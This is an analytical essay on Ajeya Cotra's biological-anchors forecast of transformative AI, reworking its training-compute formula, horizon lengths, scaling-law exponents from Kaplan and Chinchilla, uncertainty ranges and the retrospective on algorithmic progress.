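Most of Cotra's weight, 65%, goes to a route that takes only the model's size from the brain. Experience with artificial networks then supplies the amount of data a model of that size needs:

training FLOP = F × H × D, where D = K·P^α

F is the FLOP the model uses per subjective second, the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words per second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, as Epoch AI explains. P is the number of parameters and D is the number of data points. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience per data point. K and α are the prefactor and exponent of a power law.

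Cotra sets F at 1e16, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for the quality of 2020 designs. She derives P from F by estimating the FLOP per second used per parameter. Typical networks use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she expects a transformative model to run 0.1 to 10 times per subjective second. That gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second per parameter, so a model with an F of 1e16 has between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. She settles on 3e14, close to the number of synapses in the brain. The range for this conversion spans four orders of magnitude, as does Carlsmith's range for the brain's FLOP/s.

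For H she considers three ranges:

| Horizon | Range | Median | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 1e38 | 15% |

Successive median horizons differ by a factor of 1,000, so the FLOP medians should too, but these differ by a factor of about 3,000. Epoch AI's summary gives 1e32, 3e34 and 1e37, which differ by a factor of about 300. Both sets could come from rounding 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37 in opposite directions.

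A smaller example shows how the formula works. Cotra asks what it would take to train a model that learns a new video game as fast as a person does. She guesses that it needs 3e9 parameters, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour, and uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8:

- data points: 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 = 6.5e10
- training FLOP: 1e11 × 3,600 × 6.5e10 = 2.3e25

Her total of 2e25 agrees with this, but her printed formula uses 1e11, the FLOP rate, where it should use the number of parameters. The formula as printed gives 4e26, about 17 times too much.

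An error in F affects the result twice, because a model that takes more compute to run also has more parameters and so needs more data. If P is proportional to F, training FLOP rises as F^(1+α), or F^1.8 when α is 0.8. Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude for the brain therefore becomes more than seven for training, though it stays at four on the lifetime route.

Cotra also gives 10% weight to each of two other routes. One keeps F and a long horizon but sets P at 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome, for a median of 3e33 FLOP. The other adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. She assumes 1e21 animals alive at a time, each computing at 1e4 FLOP/s, the rate of a small worm, for 1e16 seconds, which gives 1e41 FLOP. All of these totals assume the algorithms of 2020. Cotra then allowed for better algorithms and converted the totals into dates, which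 gave a forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* no longer finds that forecast plausible.

### How much experience one data point takes

The horizon length measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is short for a program that predicts text, which gets feedback on every word, and years long for one that spends years writing a novel and is graded only on the finished book. The horizon length covers nine orders of magnitude, and Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty.

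She based her case for long horizons on evolution. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does, and she doubted that researchers could design such a good learning method by hand, so training would have to discover one. Natural selection discovered one by testing animals over whole generations, so her first guess was that a data point takes months or years.

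There are also ways to get feedback sooner. Human supervisors can reward steps that usually lead to good results, as adults do with children. A model can imitate experts, or build long chains of reasoning out of short steps it has already learned. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 used a horizon of about two minutes and defeated human players, although a match lasts about 20 minutes.

A real training run would mix horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. If 1% of data points last a year and the rest last a second, the average is 3.7 days. In another of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the data goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of the remainder goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. Nobody has measured q, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which multiplies the training compute by 150,000.

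The formula also assumes that the experience needed is proportional to the horizon. *the effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a forum discussion of experiments with reinforcement learning (training by reward), reports a different pattern. In a toy task built on a standard set of images, the researchers varied how far ahead the algorithm looked for rewards. The number of samples needed was the sum of a fixed part and a part proportional to the horizon:

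samples = a + b·h

If a is 1,000 times b, lengthening the horizon from one step to 1,000 only doubles the samples, whereas Cotra's formula would multiply them by 1,000. That would lower the long-horizon estimates, but the experiment left out the difficulty of learning from rare rewards, which would raise them. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that it is quite hard to get quantitative predictions of training compute from horizon length. Cotra's medians for medium and long horizons are better read as scenarios than as estimates.

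### The exponent rises from 0.74 to 1

Researchers have measured α much more carefully than H, though only for small models by the brain's standards. An early and influential figure came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. They report two relationships with almost the same number in them:

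- To avoid overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training text that don't carry over to new text, data should grow as P^0.74. A model eight times as large needs about five times as much data.
- To get the lowest loss from a compute budget C, P should grow as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27.

Under the second relationship, data grows as P^(0.27/0.73), or P^0.37, an exponent half as large as the first. More generally, if P grows as C^g, then α is (1 − g)/g.

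Kaplan's results don't determine which exponent a forecaster should use. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) starts from the formula behind the first relationship and finds the model size that minimises loss for a fixed amount of compute. Data again grows as P^0.74, so P grows as C^0.57. Kaplan and colleagues got C^0.73 from a different formula, fitted to how loss falls during training. Cotra's model used 0.8 for α, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

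Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponents in three ways:

1. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and found which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. P grew as C^0.50 and data as C^0.50, so α is 1.
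2. They fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and fitted a curve to find the best size. The exponents were 0.49 and 0.51, so α is 1.04.
3. They fitted one formula for loss to all the runs. The exponents were 0.46 and 0.54, so α is 1.17.

They then tested the result on a larger model. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

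The table applies each exponent to Cotra's model with 3e14 parameters. The first four rows start from GPT-3, which has 1.75e11 parameters and was trained on 3e11 tokens. The last row uses the new rule of thumb.

| Rule | Data for 3e14 parameters |
|---|---|
| α = 0.37 | 4.7e12 |
| α = 0.74 | 7.4e13 |
| α = 0.8 | 1.2e14 |
| α = 1 | 5.1e14 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 6e15 |

Raising α from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the data by about four. Replacing GPT-3's 1.7 tokens per parameter with 20 multiplies it by another factor of 12, so changing the prefactor has a larger effect than changing the exponent.

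### The recalculation that added 2.5 orders of magnitude

After the Chinchilla result, a forum commenter reran a replica of Cotra's model with α changed from 0.8 ± 0.2 to 1 ± 0.1. The commenter also raised the data for a trillion-parameter model from a median of 10^11.2 (1.6e11) data points to 2.1e13, the number of tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for that size. Together, these changes raised the median training compute by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, the 5th percentile by about 2 and the 95th by about 3.5.

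For a model with 1e14 parameters, which is two orders of magnitude larger than the reference model, the increase breaks down as follows:

- new value at a trillion parameters: log₁₀(2.1e13/1.6e11) = 2.1 orders of magnitude
- new exponent: 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 orders of magnitude

The exponent's share grows with distance from the reference size and reaches 1.0 at 1e17 parameters, the top of Cotra's range.

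This breakdown also depends on the choice of reference size. In the formula D = K·P^α, the prefactor K is the amount of data for a one-parameter model. K falls from 40 to 21 in the replica, so a forecaster who compared the formulas term by term would conclude that the new prefactor lowers the estimate and the exponent accounts for the whole increase. A trillion parameters is a more sensible reference because it is much closer to the size of the models researchers have trained.

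The size of the increase also depends on the starting formula. At 1e14 parameters, the replica's old settings give 6e12 data points. The formula in Cotra's video-game example gives 2.7e14, and switching from that formula to the new settings would add less than one order of magnitude.

Other commentators expected a smaller effect. nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* points out that Cotra's prior for α was broad and already gave substantial weight to values of 1 or more. In the same discussion, Jacob Hilton considered only the exponent. For a model 100,000 times larger than current ones, raising α by 0.2 multiplies the compute by 100,000^0.2, or 10, which he thought would delay the forecast by a few years.

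### Why the two exponents disagreed

Much of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 seems to come from how researchers counted parameters. A language model represents each token in its vocabulary with a list of numbers called an embedding. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of both the parameter and compute counts, because models of different depths then fell on a single trend. Hoffmann and colleagues included them in both.

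Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out what this difference does to the exponent. Using the sizes of Hoffmann's models, they found that the number of embedding parameters is about 47,491 times the cube root of the number of other parameters:

| Other parameters | Embedding parameters | Embeddings as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1e6 | 4.7e6 | 83% |
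| 1e7 | 1.0e7 | 51% |
| 1e9 | 4.7e7 | 5% |
| 1e11 | 2.2e8 | 0.2% |

In a large model the embeddings hardly matter, but many of Kaplan's models were small. To see the effect, take the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to loss, where E, A, B, u and v are constants:

loss = E + A/P^u + B/D^v

For a fixed compute budget C, the best P grows as C^(v/(u + v)). In very small models, most parameters are embeddings, so the total grows only as the cube root of the number of non-embedding parameters. Loss then falls with exponent u/3 in the non-embedding count, and the exponent on compute becomes v/(u/3 + v). With u = 0.348 and v = 0.366, the exponent on compute rises from 0.51 to 0.76.

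Pearce and Song then simulated 20 models covering Kaplan's range of sizes, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, not counting embeddings. They fitted a power law and got an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with Hoffmann's original constants, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

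Changing units can therefore change an exponent. Leaving out embeddings changes the exponent because they make up a smaller share of larger models. If their share were the same in every model, leaving them out would multiply P by a constant and change only the prefactor.

Hoffmann and colleagues had offered a different explanation. During training, developers gradually reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model. Losses recorded partway through were worse than they would have been with a shorter schedule, which made training on less data look less effective than it is. When Pearce and Song matched the schedule to the length of training in their tiny models, they found a small effect in the opposite direction, with the exponent rising from 0.46 to 0.49. Results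 from models that small can't rule out a larger effect in bigger ones, but the embedding explanation accounts for nearly all of the gap without it.

### Refits and newer estimates

The third of Hoffmann's methods had errors of its own. Epoch AI's replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), refitted the loss formula, and the new constants make P grow as C^0.51 instead of C^0.46. The difference looks minor, but it has a large effect on a brain-sized model. With the constants that Pearce and Song list for each fit, the best amount of data is:

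| Parameters | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 7e10 (Chinchilla) | 4.6e12 tokens | 1.3e12 tokens |
| 3e14 (Cotra's central value) | 9.7e16 tokens | 3.7e15 tokens |

Two fits to runs from the same study differ by a factor of 3.6 at Chinchilla's size and by a factor of 26 at Cotra's 3e14 parameters. The refit is more believable because it agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods and with the amount of data used to train Chinchilla itself. But Cotra's model is almost 20,000 times larger than the largest model in the fit, and Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their line was already curving at the high end.

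The rule of thumb holds under some changes in how researchers count parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeated the fit with three slightly different versions of the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper. The best ratio stayed around 20 tokens per parameter, falling by 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute. Leaving out the embeddings changes the total more than switching between these versions does.

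Two papers from 2026 propose changes to the loss formula. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that loss falls as the cube root of both P and D:

loss = E + c_P/P^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3)

When the exponents are equal, α is 1 and the best number of tokens per parameter is (c_D/c_P)³. A twofold change in c_D/c_P therefore changes that number eightfold. The formula fits both Hoffmann's runs and a newer collection called Farseer.

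*Skaling* (2026) also uses Farseer but fits a different formula that links the effects of size and data. In one test, this formula's error on the most distant extrapolations was 1.57, against 9.82 for Hoffmann's formula. With a fuller set of runs, the two errors were almost equal, so the choice of formula matters more when there are fewer runs to fit.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the model and its training data. Higher-quality text lowers the ratio, according to a result that *Chinchilla Scaling* cites. For models trained on molecular structures, *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026) finds that the ratio shrinks as compute grows. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) studies networks whose units signal with spikes, as neurons do. Its largest compute-optimal model pairs 2.44 billion parameters with 7.1 billion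 tokens, a ratio of 2.9. If a brain-sized model had a similar ratio, it would need 9e14 training tokens instead of 6e15. The paper also reports its exponent under three ways of counting parameters, and its two fitting methods agree when they count parameters the same way.

### What counts as data

The D in these formulas has the same problem as the P, because researchers measure data in several units. Kaplan and colleagues typically trained a model for 250,000 updates, using 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens for each. At Cotra's conversion of about three tokens per second of reading, the same training run contains:

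| Unit | Data in one run |
|---|---|
| Updates | 2.5e5 |
| Sequences (updates × batch size) | 1.3e8 |
| Tokens | 1.3e11 |
| Subjective seconds | 4.4e10 |

A ratio of one data point per parameter therefore has no special meaning. For a model with 3e14 parameters, it could mean 3e14 tokens or 3e14 sequences, and the sequences would contain a thousand times as much text.

Tokens aren't a fixed unit either. In Kaplan's data, 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, and another tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) would have produced a different number. Kaplan and colleagues warn that the constants in their formulas depend on this choice and have no fundamental meaning. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) compares scaling across tokenizers and leaves embeddings out of its parameter counts to keep models with different vocabulary sizes comparable. Pearce and Song recommend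 counting all parameters, so both methods are likely to remain in use.

If the conversion between units is constant, only the prefactor changes. Converting tokens to sequences of 1,024 divides K by 1,024 and leaves α alone. But the number of tokens per update isn't constant. On Kaplan's figures, the best batch size grows as C^0.24 and the number of updates as C^0.03. For a model a thousand times larger, compute grows by a factor of about 13,000, and the two units give:

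- tokens: 13 times as many, so α = 0.37
- updates: 1.3 times as many, so α = 0.04

Both exponents describe the same training runs. Using the second exponent with a prefactor measured in tokens would badly underestimate the data needed to train a larger model.

Cotra's central model, which has 3e14 parameters, is a useful check on the conversion to seconds. At 20 tokens per parameter, it needs 6e15 tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it.

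- in tokens: 6 × 3e14 × 6e15 = 1.1e31 FLOP
- in subjective seconds: 6e15/3 = 2e15 seconds, × 1e16 FLOP per second = 2e31 FLOP

The two answers agree to within a factor of two, so Cotra's F and P are roughly consistent with how language models work. Training compute is also proportional to the horizon length, which is the length of each data point. Cotra's method assumes that a harder task needs as many data points as predicting text, but longer ones. If each of the 6e15 data points lasts 32 seconds (her median for short horizons), training takes 1.9e33 FLOP, about 100 times as much as when each data point is a single token.

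### Whether a brain's size belongs in a compute-optimal rule

A more basic objection is that the brain did not evolve under any of these rules. Hoffmann's rule divides a compute budget between model size and data to minimize loss. Brain size instead reflects tradeoffs among calories, head size and the length of childhood, so it is not necessarily a good size for a model in a training run.

The brain doesn't look compute-optimal if a token is the unit of data. Reading 6e15 tokens would take a person about 63 million years, two million times the 32 years Cotra allows for growing up. One reply is that words are a small part of what people learn from. By Moravec's accounting, each of the million fibres leaving a retina sends about ten signals per second. Over 32 years, or about a billion seconds, the two eyes would send 2e16 signals, more than the 6e15 data points the rule requires. However,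 a signal from one fibre may be worth far less than a token, and nobody knows how many signals equal one token.

Evolutionary arguments can suggest that the brain is either too small or too large to be compute-optimal. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* notes that extra neurons require calories and add weight, while a species loses nothing by taking a long time to evolve. If evolution counts as the brain's training, the brain may therefore resemble a small model trained for as long as training helps. By the formula in Kaplan's paper, a compute-optimal model with the same loss would be only 2 to 2.25 times larger, which is negligible beside the other uncertainties. If childhood counts as the training instead, doubling its length gives an animal more chances to die before it reproduces, which may be a greater disadvantage than doubling the size of its brain. In that case, the brain is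 large for the amount it learns, and an artificial model could match it with fewer parameters and more data.

Fixing the size in advance also has an odd consequence, which nostalgebraist describes. Hoffmann and colleagues found a cheaper way to reach any given loss, which ought to bring powerful AI closer. In Cotra's model it does the reverse, because the model must still have 3e14 parameters and each parameter now calls for more data. Gopher makes the effect easy to calculate. With 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it took about 5.0e23 FLOP to train. There are two ways to apply the new rule:

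- keep Gopher's size and use 20 tokens per parameter: 9.4e24 FLOP, 19 times as much
- keep Gopher's loss and use the best size, by the refitted formula: 4.7e10 parameters, 8.9e11 tokens and 2.5e23 FLOP, half as much

The same discovery raises the estimate by a factor of 19 or halves it, depending on what the forecaster holds constant. The rule doesn't require either choice. It gives the model size and amount of data that minimize loss for a fixed training budget, not the minimum data a model of a given size needs to learn something useful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model needs fewer tokens than a smaller one to reach the same loss.

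Holding size constant is still defensible if evolution trained the brain close to optimally for its size, because matching it would then take both a brain-sized model and the full amount of data. It is also defensible if some abilities appear only in models above a certain size, however well smaller ones are trained. Otherwise, holding performance constant makes more sense. But a forecaster would then have to know what loss a model needs to match a person, and can't get that number by counting neurons, synapses and spikes.

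## What the errors add up to and how the forecasts have fared

Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s spans four orders of magnitude, of which one comes from the number of synapses, one from the average firing rate and two from the FLOP per synaptic event. The true value is near either end only if all three inputs are off in the same direction, so the full range overstates the uncertainty unless the errors are correlated.

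### Combining the ranges

Multiplying numbers is the same as adding their logarithms, and independent errors partly cancel when they add. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the widths of the three ranges in orders of magnitude, the combined width is

w = √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²) = √(1² + 1² + 2²) = 2.4

This method, called adding in quadrature, gives a range of 6e13 to 1.7e16 FLOP/s, centred on the logarithmic midpoint of 1e15. It assumes that all the ranges have the same probability of containing their true values and that the errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. Other shapes give similar results. For example, if the ends are hard limits and every value between them is equally likely on that scale, the middle 90% of totals spans 2.3 orders of magnitude, and only 1% of totals exceed 3e16 FLOP/s.

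The squared widths also show how much of the variance comes from each input.

| Input | Width in orders of magnitude | Share of variance | Combined width without this error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per synaptic event | 2 | 67% | 1.4 |
| Number of synapses | 1 | 17% | 2.2 |
| Average firing rate | 1 | 17% | 2.2 |

Knowing the exact number of synapses and spikes would narrow the range only from 2.4 orders of magnitude to 2. The dispute over the number of neurons would add less than 1% to the variance. The ranking of these sources of uncertainty depends on the range assumed for each. If the upper limit for the average firing rate were 10 spikes per second instead of 1, the firing rate would contribute as much uncertainty as the FLOP per event, and the combined range would be 3 orders of magnitude wide.

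Learning and firing decisions need compute too. Carlsmith gives each about the same range as synaptic events, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The three requirements are added, not multiplied, so the largest dominates the total. If all three were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, the largest would have a median of 1.5e16 FLOP/s, 15 times his central figure. He stays lower because many of the changes involved in learning are slow and, by Lennie's figures, ordinary signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy. If compute follows energy use, which he calls a very naive assumption, learning would less than double the total.

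None of these ranges covers the chance that counting synaptic events is the wrong method. A bell curve 2.4 orders of magnitude wide would put 1e21 FLOP/s eight standard deviations above the centre, so needing that much would be practically impossible. Carlsmith, however, says only that the chance of needing more than that is below 10%. Nearly all of that chance must come from possibilities outside the three ranges, such as each neuron needing its own deep network.

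### Errors that move together

When errors are correlated, the formula gains a term for each pair of inputs:

w² = w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + 2(ρ₁₂w₁w₂ + ρ₁₃w₁w₃ + ρ₂₃w₂w₃)

Here ρ₁₂ is the correlation between the first two errors, from −1 to 1, and so on.

| Correlation | Combined width | Range in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 between every pair | 4.0 | 1e13–1e17 |
| 0.5 between every pair | 3.3 | 2e13–5e16 |
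| None | 2.4 | 6e13–1.7e16 |
| −1 between synapses and firing rate only | 2.0 | 1e14–1e16 |

The person making the estimate can introduce a positive correlation between the inputs. Someone who expects the brain to need little compute may choose low values for every input, and Carlsmith says his low and high choices were not fully independent. If the experts he consulted leaned towards low figures, that could also shift all the inputs at once.

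The brain's limited energy supply has the opposite effect, because neurons with more synapses have energy for fewer spikes. By Lennie's figures, this cancels about half of any error in the synapse count, which narrows the combined range only slightly, from 2.4 orders of magnitude to 2.3. A shared bias can widen the range by more than this because it also affects the FLOP per event, the most uncertain input. The range is therefore probably between 2.4 and 4 orders of magnitude wide, even if the method is right.

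### Many reports, one brain figure

Several independent estimates near 1e15 would justify a narrower range. For n estimates with the same standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ between every pair, the standard deviation of their average is

σ·√((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n)

Five independent estimates would cut the uncertainty to 0.45σ. With a correlation of 0.9, five estimates would cut it only to 0.96σ, and five copies of the same estimate wouldn't reduce it at all.

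Much of the literature that uses 1e15 is closer to the last case. Carlsmith writes that his investigation grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, and that Cotra's investigation draws on his own. Her central figure for the brain is also 1e15. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI might automate the economy builds on Cotra's work. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which simulates the economic effects of automation, cites Moravec and Cotra as inspirations for its link between compute and the share of tasks that AI can do. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, which allows 1e15 FLOP/s per mind, lists Carlsmith among earlier attempts to count basic operations. These works contribute their own evidence on economics and AI, but they don't provide new measurements of the brain.

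People who reuse the figure also tend to drop its conditions. Carlsmith's best-guess median of about 1e15 is for running one type of brain model, and he says it isn't the brain's unique equivalent in FLOP/s. Moravec's retina estimate is more independent because it uses a different method. With a realistic size for the retina, it gives about 4e12.

### Ranking the links in a training estimate

Cotra's main method for estimating training compute adds more uncertain steps. If the data exponent is 1, a tenfold error in the brain's FLOP/s becomes a hundredfold error in training compute. The table shows the effect of each step, using the ranges she and Carlsmith give.

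| Source of uncertainty | Width in its own units | Width in training FLOP | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon length | 9 | 9 | 65% |
| FLOP per synaptic event | 2 | 4 | 13% |
| FLOP per subjective second per parameter | 4 | 4 | 13% |
| Number of synapses | 1 | 2 | 3% |
| Average firing rate | 1 | 2 | 3% |
| Data for a model of a given size | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2% |

(The last row compares the 1.2e14 data points that a model of Cotra's central size needs under her original exponent with the 6e15 it needs under the Chinchilla rule.)

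Adding these in quadrature gives about 11 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the extremes gives nearly 23. The two inputs that neuroscientists could measure better, synapses and firing rates, account for only 6% of the variance. Horizon length accounts for ten times as much, and its estimate comes from machine learning and guesswork about evolution. Cotra didn't use one bell curve for everything, so these shares are rough, but no reasonable change to them would make the biological inputs the largest source of variance.

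### Turning orders of magnitude into years

To estimate when an AI system will arrive, forecasters compare the compute it needs with the compute developers will have. They usually measure both in effective compute, which multiplies physical compute by the gains from better algorithms since a reference year. In an example from Davidson's 2023 report for Coefficient Giving, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software.

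If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 1/log₁₀ g years to grow tenfold. That is 1.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and just under one year at 10.7-fold.

| Error | Orders of magnitude of training FLOP | Delay at 3.6-fold growth | Delay at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses, counted once | 1 | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| FLOP per synaptic event, counted once | 2 | 3.6 years | 1.9 years |
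| Carlsmith's whole range, counted once | 4 | 7.2 years | 3.9 years |
| Carlsmith's whole range, counted twice | 8 | 14 years | 7.8 years |
| Horizon length | 9 | 16 years | 8.7 years |

Counting once suits the lifetime estimate, and counting twice suits the route through parameters and data.

Faster growth makes the brain figure matter less, but the growth rate is itself uncertain. On a graph of the logarithm of effective compute against time, the growth rate is the slope, so it behaves like a scaling exponent, and the distance multiplies the error. If developers have D orders of magnitude to cover, they need

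years = D/log₁₀ g

Astral Codex Ten, a blog by Scott Alexander, puts the gap in training compute in Cotra's forecast at about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP, an increase of that size reaches 3e35 FLOP, which is between her medians for medium and long horizons. This would take 21.6 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold annual growth, a difference of about ten years. At the slower rate, the training requirement would have to be off by 5.5 orders of magnitude to move the date by as much.

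### What went wrong in Cotra's forecast

The two growth rates come from John Crox's 2025 comparison of Davidson's model, which inherited much from Cotra's, with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They expected algorithms to improve 1.3-fold a year, which implies 2.8-fold growth in physical compute. Physical compute for the largest training runs actually grew 3.6-fold a year, which matches their forecast for effective compute only by coincidence, and algorithmic progress made each FLOP 3.0 times as effective each year.

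The table corrects the two inputs separately and shows how long twelve orders of magnitude would take.

| Physical compute per year | Efficiency per year | Effective compute per year | Years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8× (expected) | 1.3× (expected) | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| 3.6× (actual) | 1.3× (expected) | 4.7× | 17.9 |
| 2.8× (expected) | 3.0× (actual) | 8.4× | 13.0 |
| 3.6× (actual) | 3.0× (actual) | 10.7× | 11.7 |

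Correcting efficiency alone removes nearly nine of the ten years. This supports Alexander's conclusion that the efficiency estimate did most of the damage.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. The best 2019 model needed 1/44 as much training compute as AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, to reach the same accuracy. The compute required therefore halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that nobody has built.

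By the formula above, that adjustment added about four years. Even without it, the source would have been too slow by nearly five. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task by 2019.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had made a related criticism. He wrote that the model was overconfident because it treated the price of compute and the efficiency of algorithms as "static singular values" instead of distributions that change over time. For example, if effective compute might grow anywhere from 2.5-fold to 10.7-fold a year, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude would take between 12 and 30 years. A model that used only 3.6-fold growth would leave out that 18-year range. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms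 would improve faster than Cotra expected, although he had two more years of data.

The retrospective provides less evidence about whether the brain figure was right. Alexander reports that keeping only the estimate for a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the forecast, because the higher and lower estimates roughly cancel. The forecast date was therefore insensitive to the choice of estimate, given Cotra's weights, but that doesn't show that transformative AI needs a brain-sized model.

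Davidson's model put the date at 2043, and Crox's corrections moved it to 2030. Alexander says 2030 matches the current mood among forecasters, but this support is also weak, because other forecasts can't confirm the date, especially when some of them share the model's method. By contrast, Crox could check Cotra's growth rates against what developers actually did.

### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

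Replacing 1.3 with 3.0 still leaves the rate of algorithmic improvement uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2-fold to 6-fold, and about 5-fold for growth in the training compute of the largest models. Multiplied together, the report's figures imply that effective compute grows 10-fold to 30-fold a year, or one order of magnitude every 8 to 12 months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 10-fold as a conservative estimate.

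Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of ability than Cotra's image classifiers. They placed 179 models on one scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks, then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k·ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

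exp(0.297/0.168) = about 6

The slope appears in an exponent, so a modest error in it has a large effect on the estimate. The first two Llama families have slopes of 0.18 and 0.20, which imply 5-fold and 4-fold progress a year, while Llama 3.1 has a slope of 0.12, which implies 20-fold. The full range runs from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold, and each slope comes from only four models. If physical compute grows 5-fold a year, effective compute could take anywhere from 5 to 17 months to grow tenfold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

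They also assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites evidence against this. One analysis accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and the remaining changes contributed a factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year. An improvement that helps large models more than small ones steepens the relationship between compute and performance, so it changes the exponent as well as the prefactor.

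This makes effective compute a less reliable unit. If most savings appear only at larger scales, a slowdown in physical compute would also slow the measured gains from algorithms. A forecaster who multiplied separate growth rates for compute and algorithms would miss this connection. *GATE* acknowledges that its version of effective compute has this limitation.

Growth rates can also change. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capabilities improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, although their method often detects accelerations in simulated data that contain none. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and where Cotra now works, found a more recent acceleration when it investigated Anthropic. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with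 an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. If the 10.7-fold yearly rate doubled in orders of magnitude, each order would take about six months, and even an eight-order error in training FLOP would move the date by only four years.

### Running a 2026 model

Run-time compute is easier to compare with the brain figure, at least for models whose developers disclose their size. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token, according to Epoch AI posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. At two FLOP per active parameter, the compute per token is

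2 × 3.2e10 = 6.4e10 FLOP

This leaves out the extra computation needed to look back over a long text. The table shows the FLOP/s for one copy at illustrative speeds.

| Tokens per second | FLOP/s | Share of 1e15 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, about a person's reading speed | 1.9e11 | 1/5,000 |
| 50 | 3.2e12 | 1/300 |
| 156 | 1e13 | 1/100 |
| 15,600 | 1e15 | 1 |

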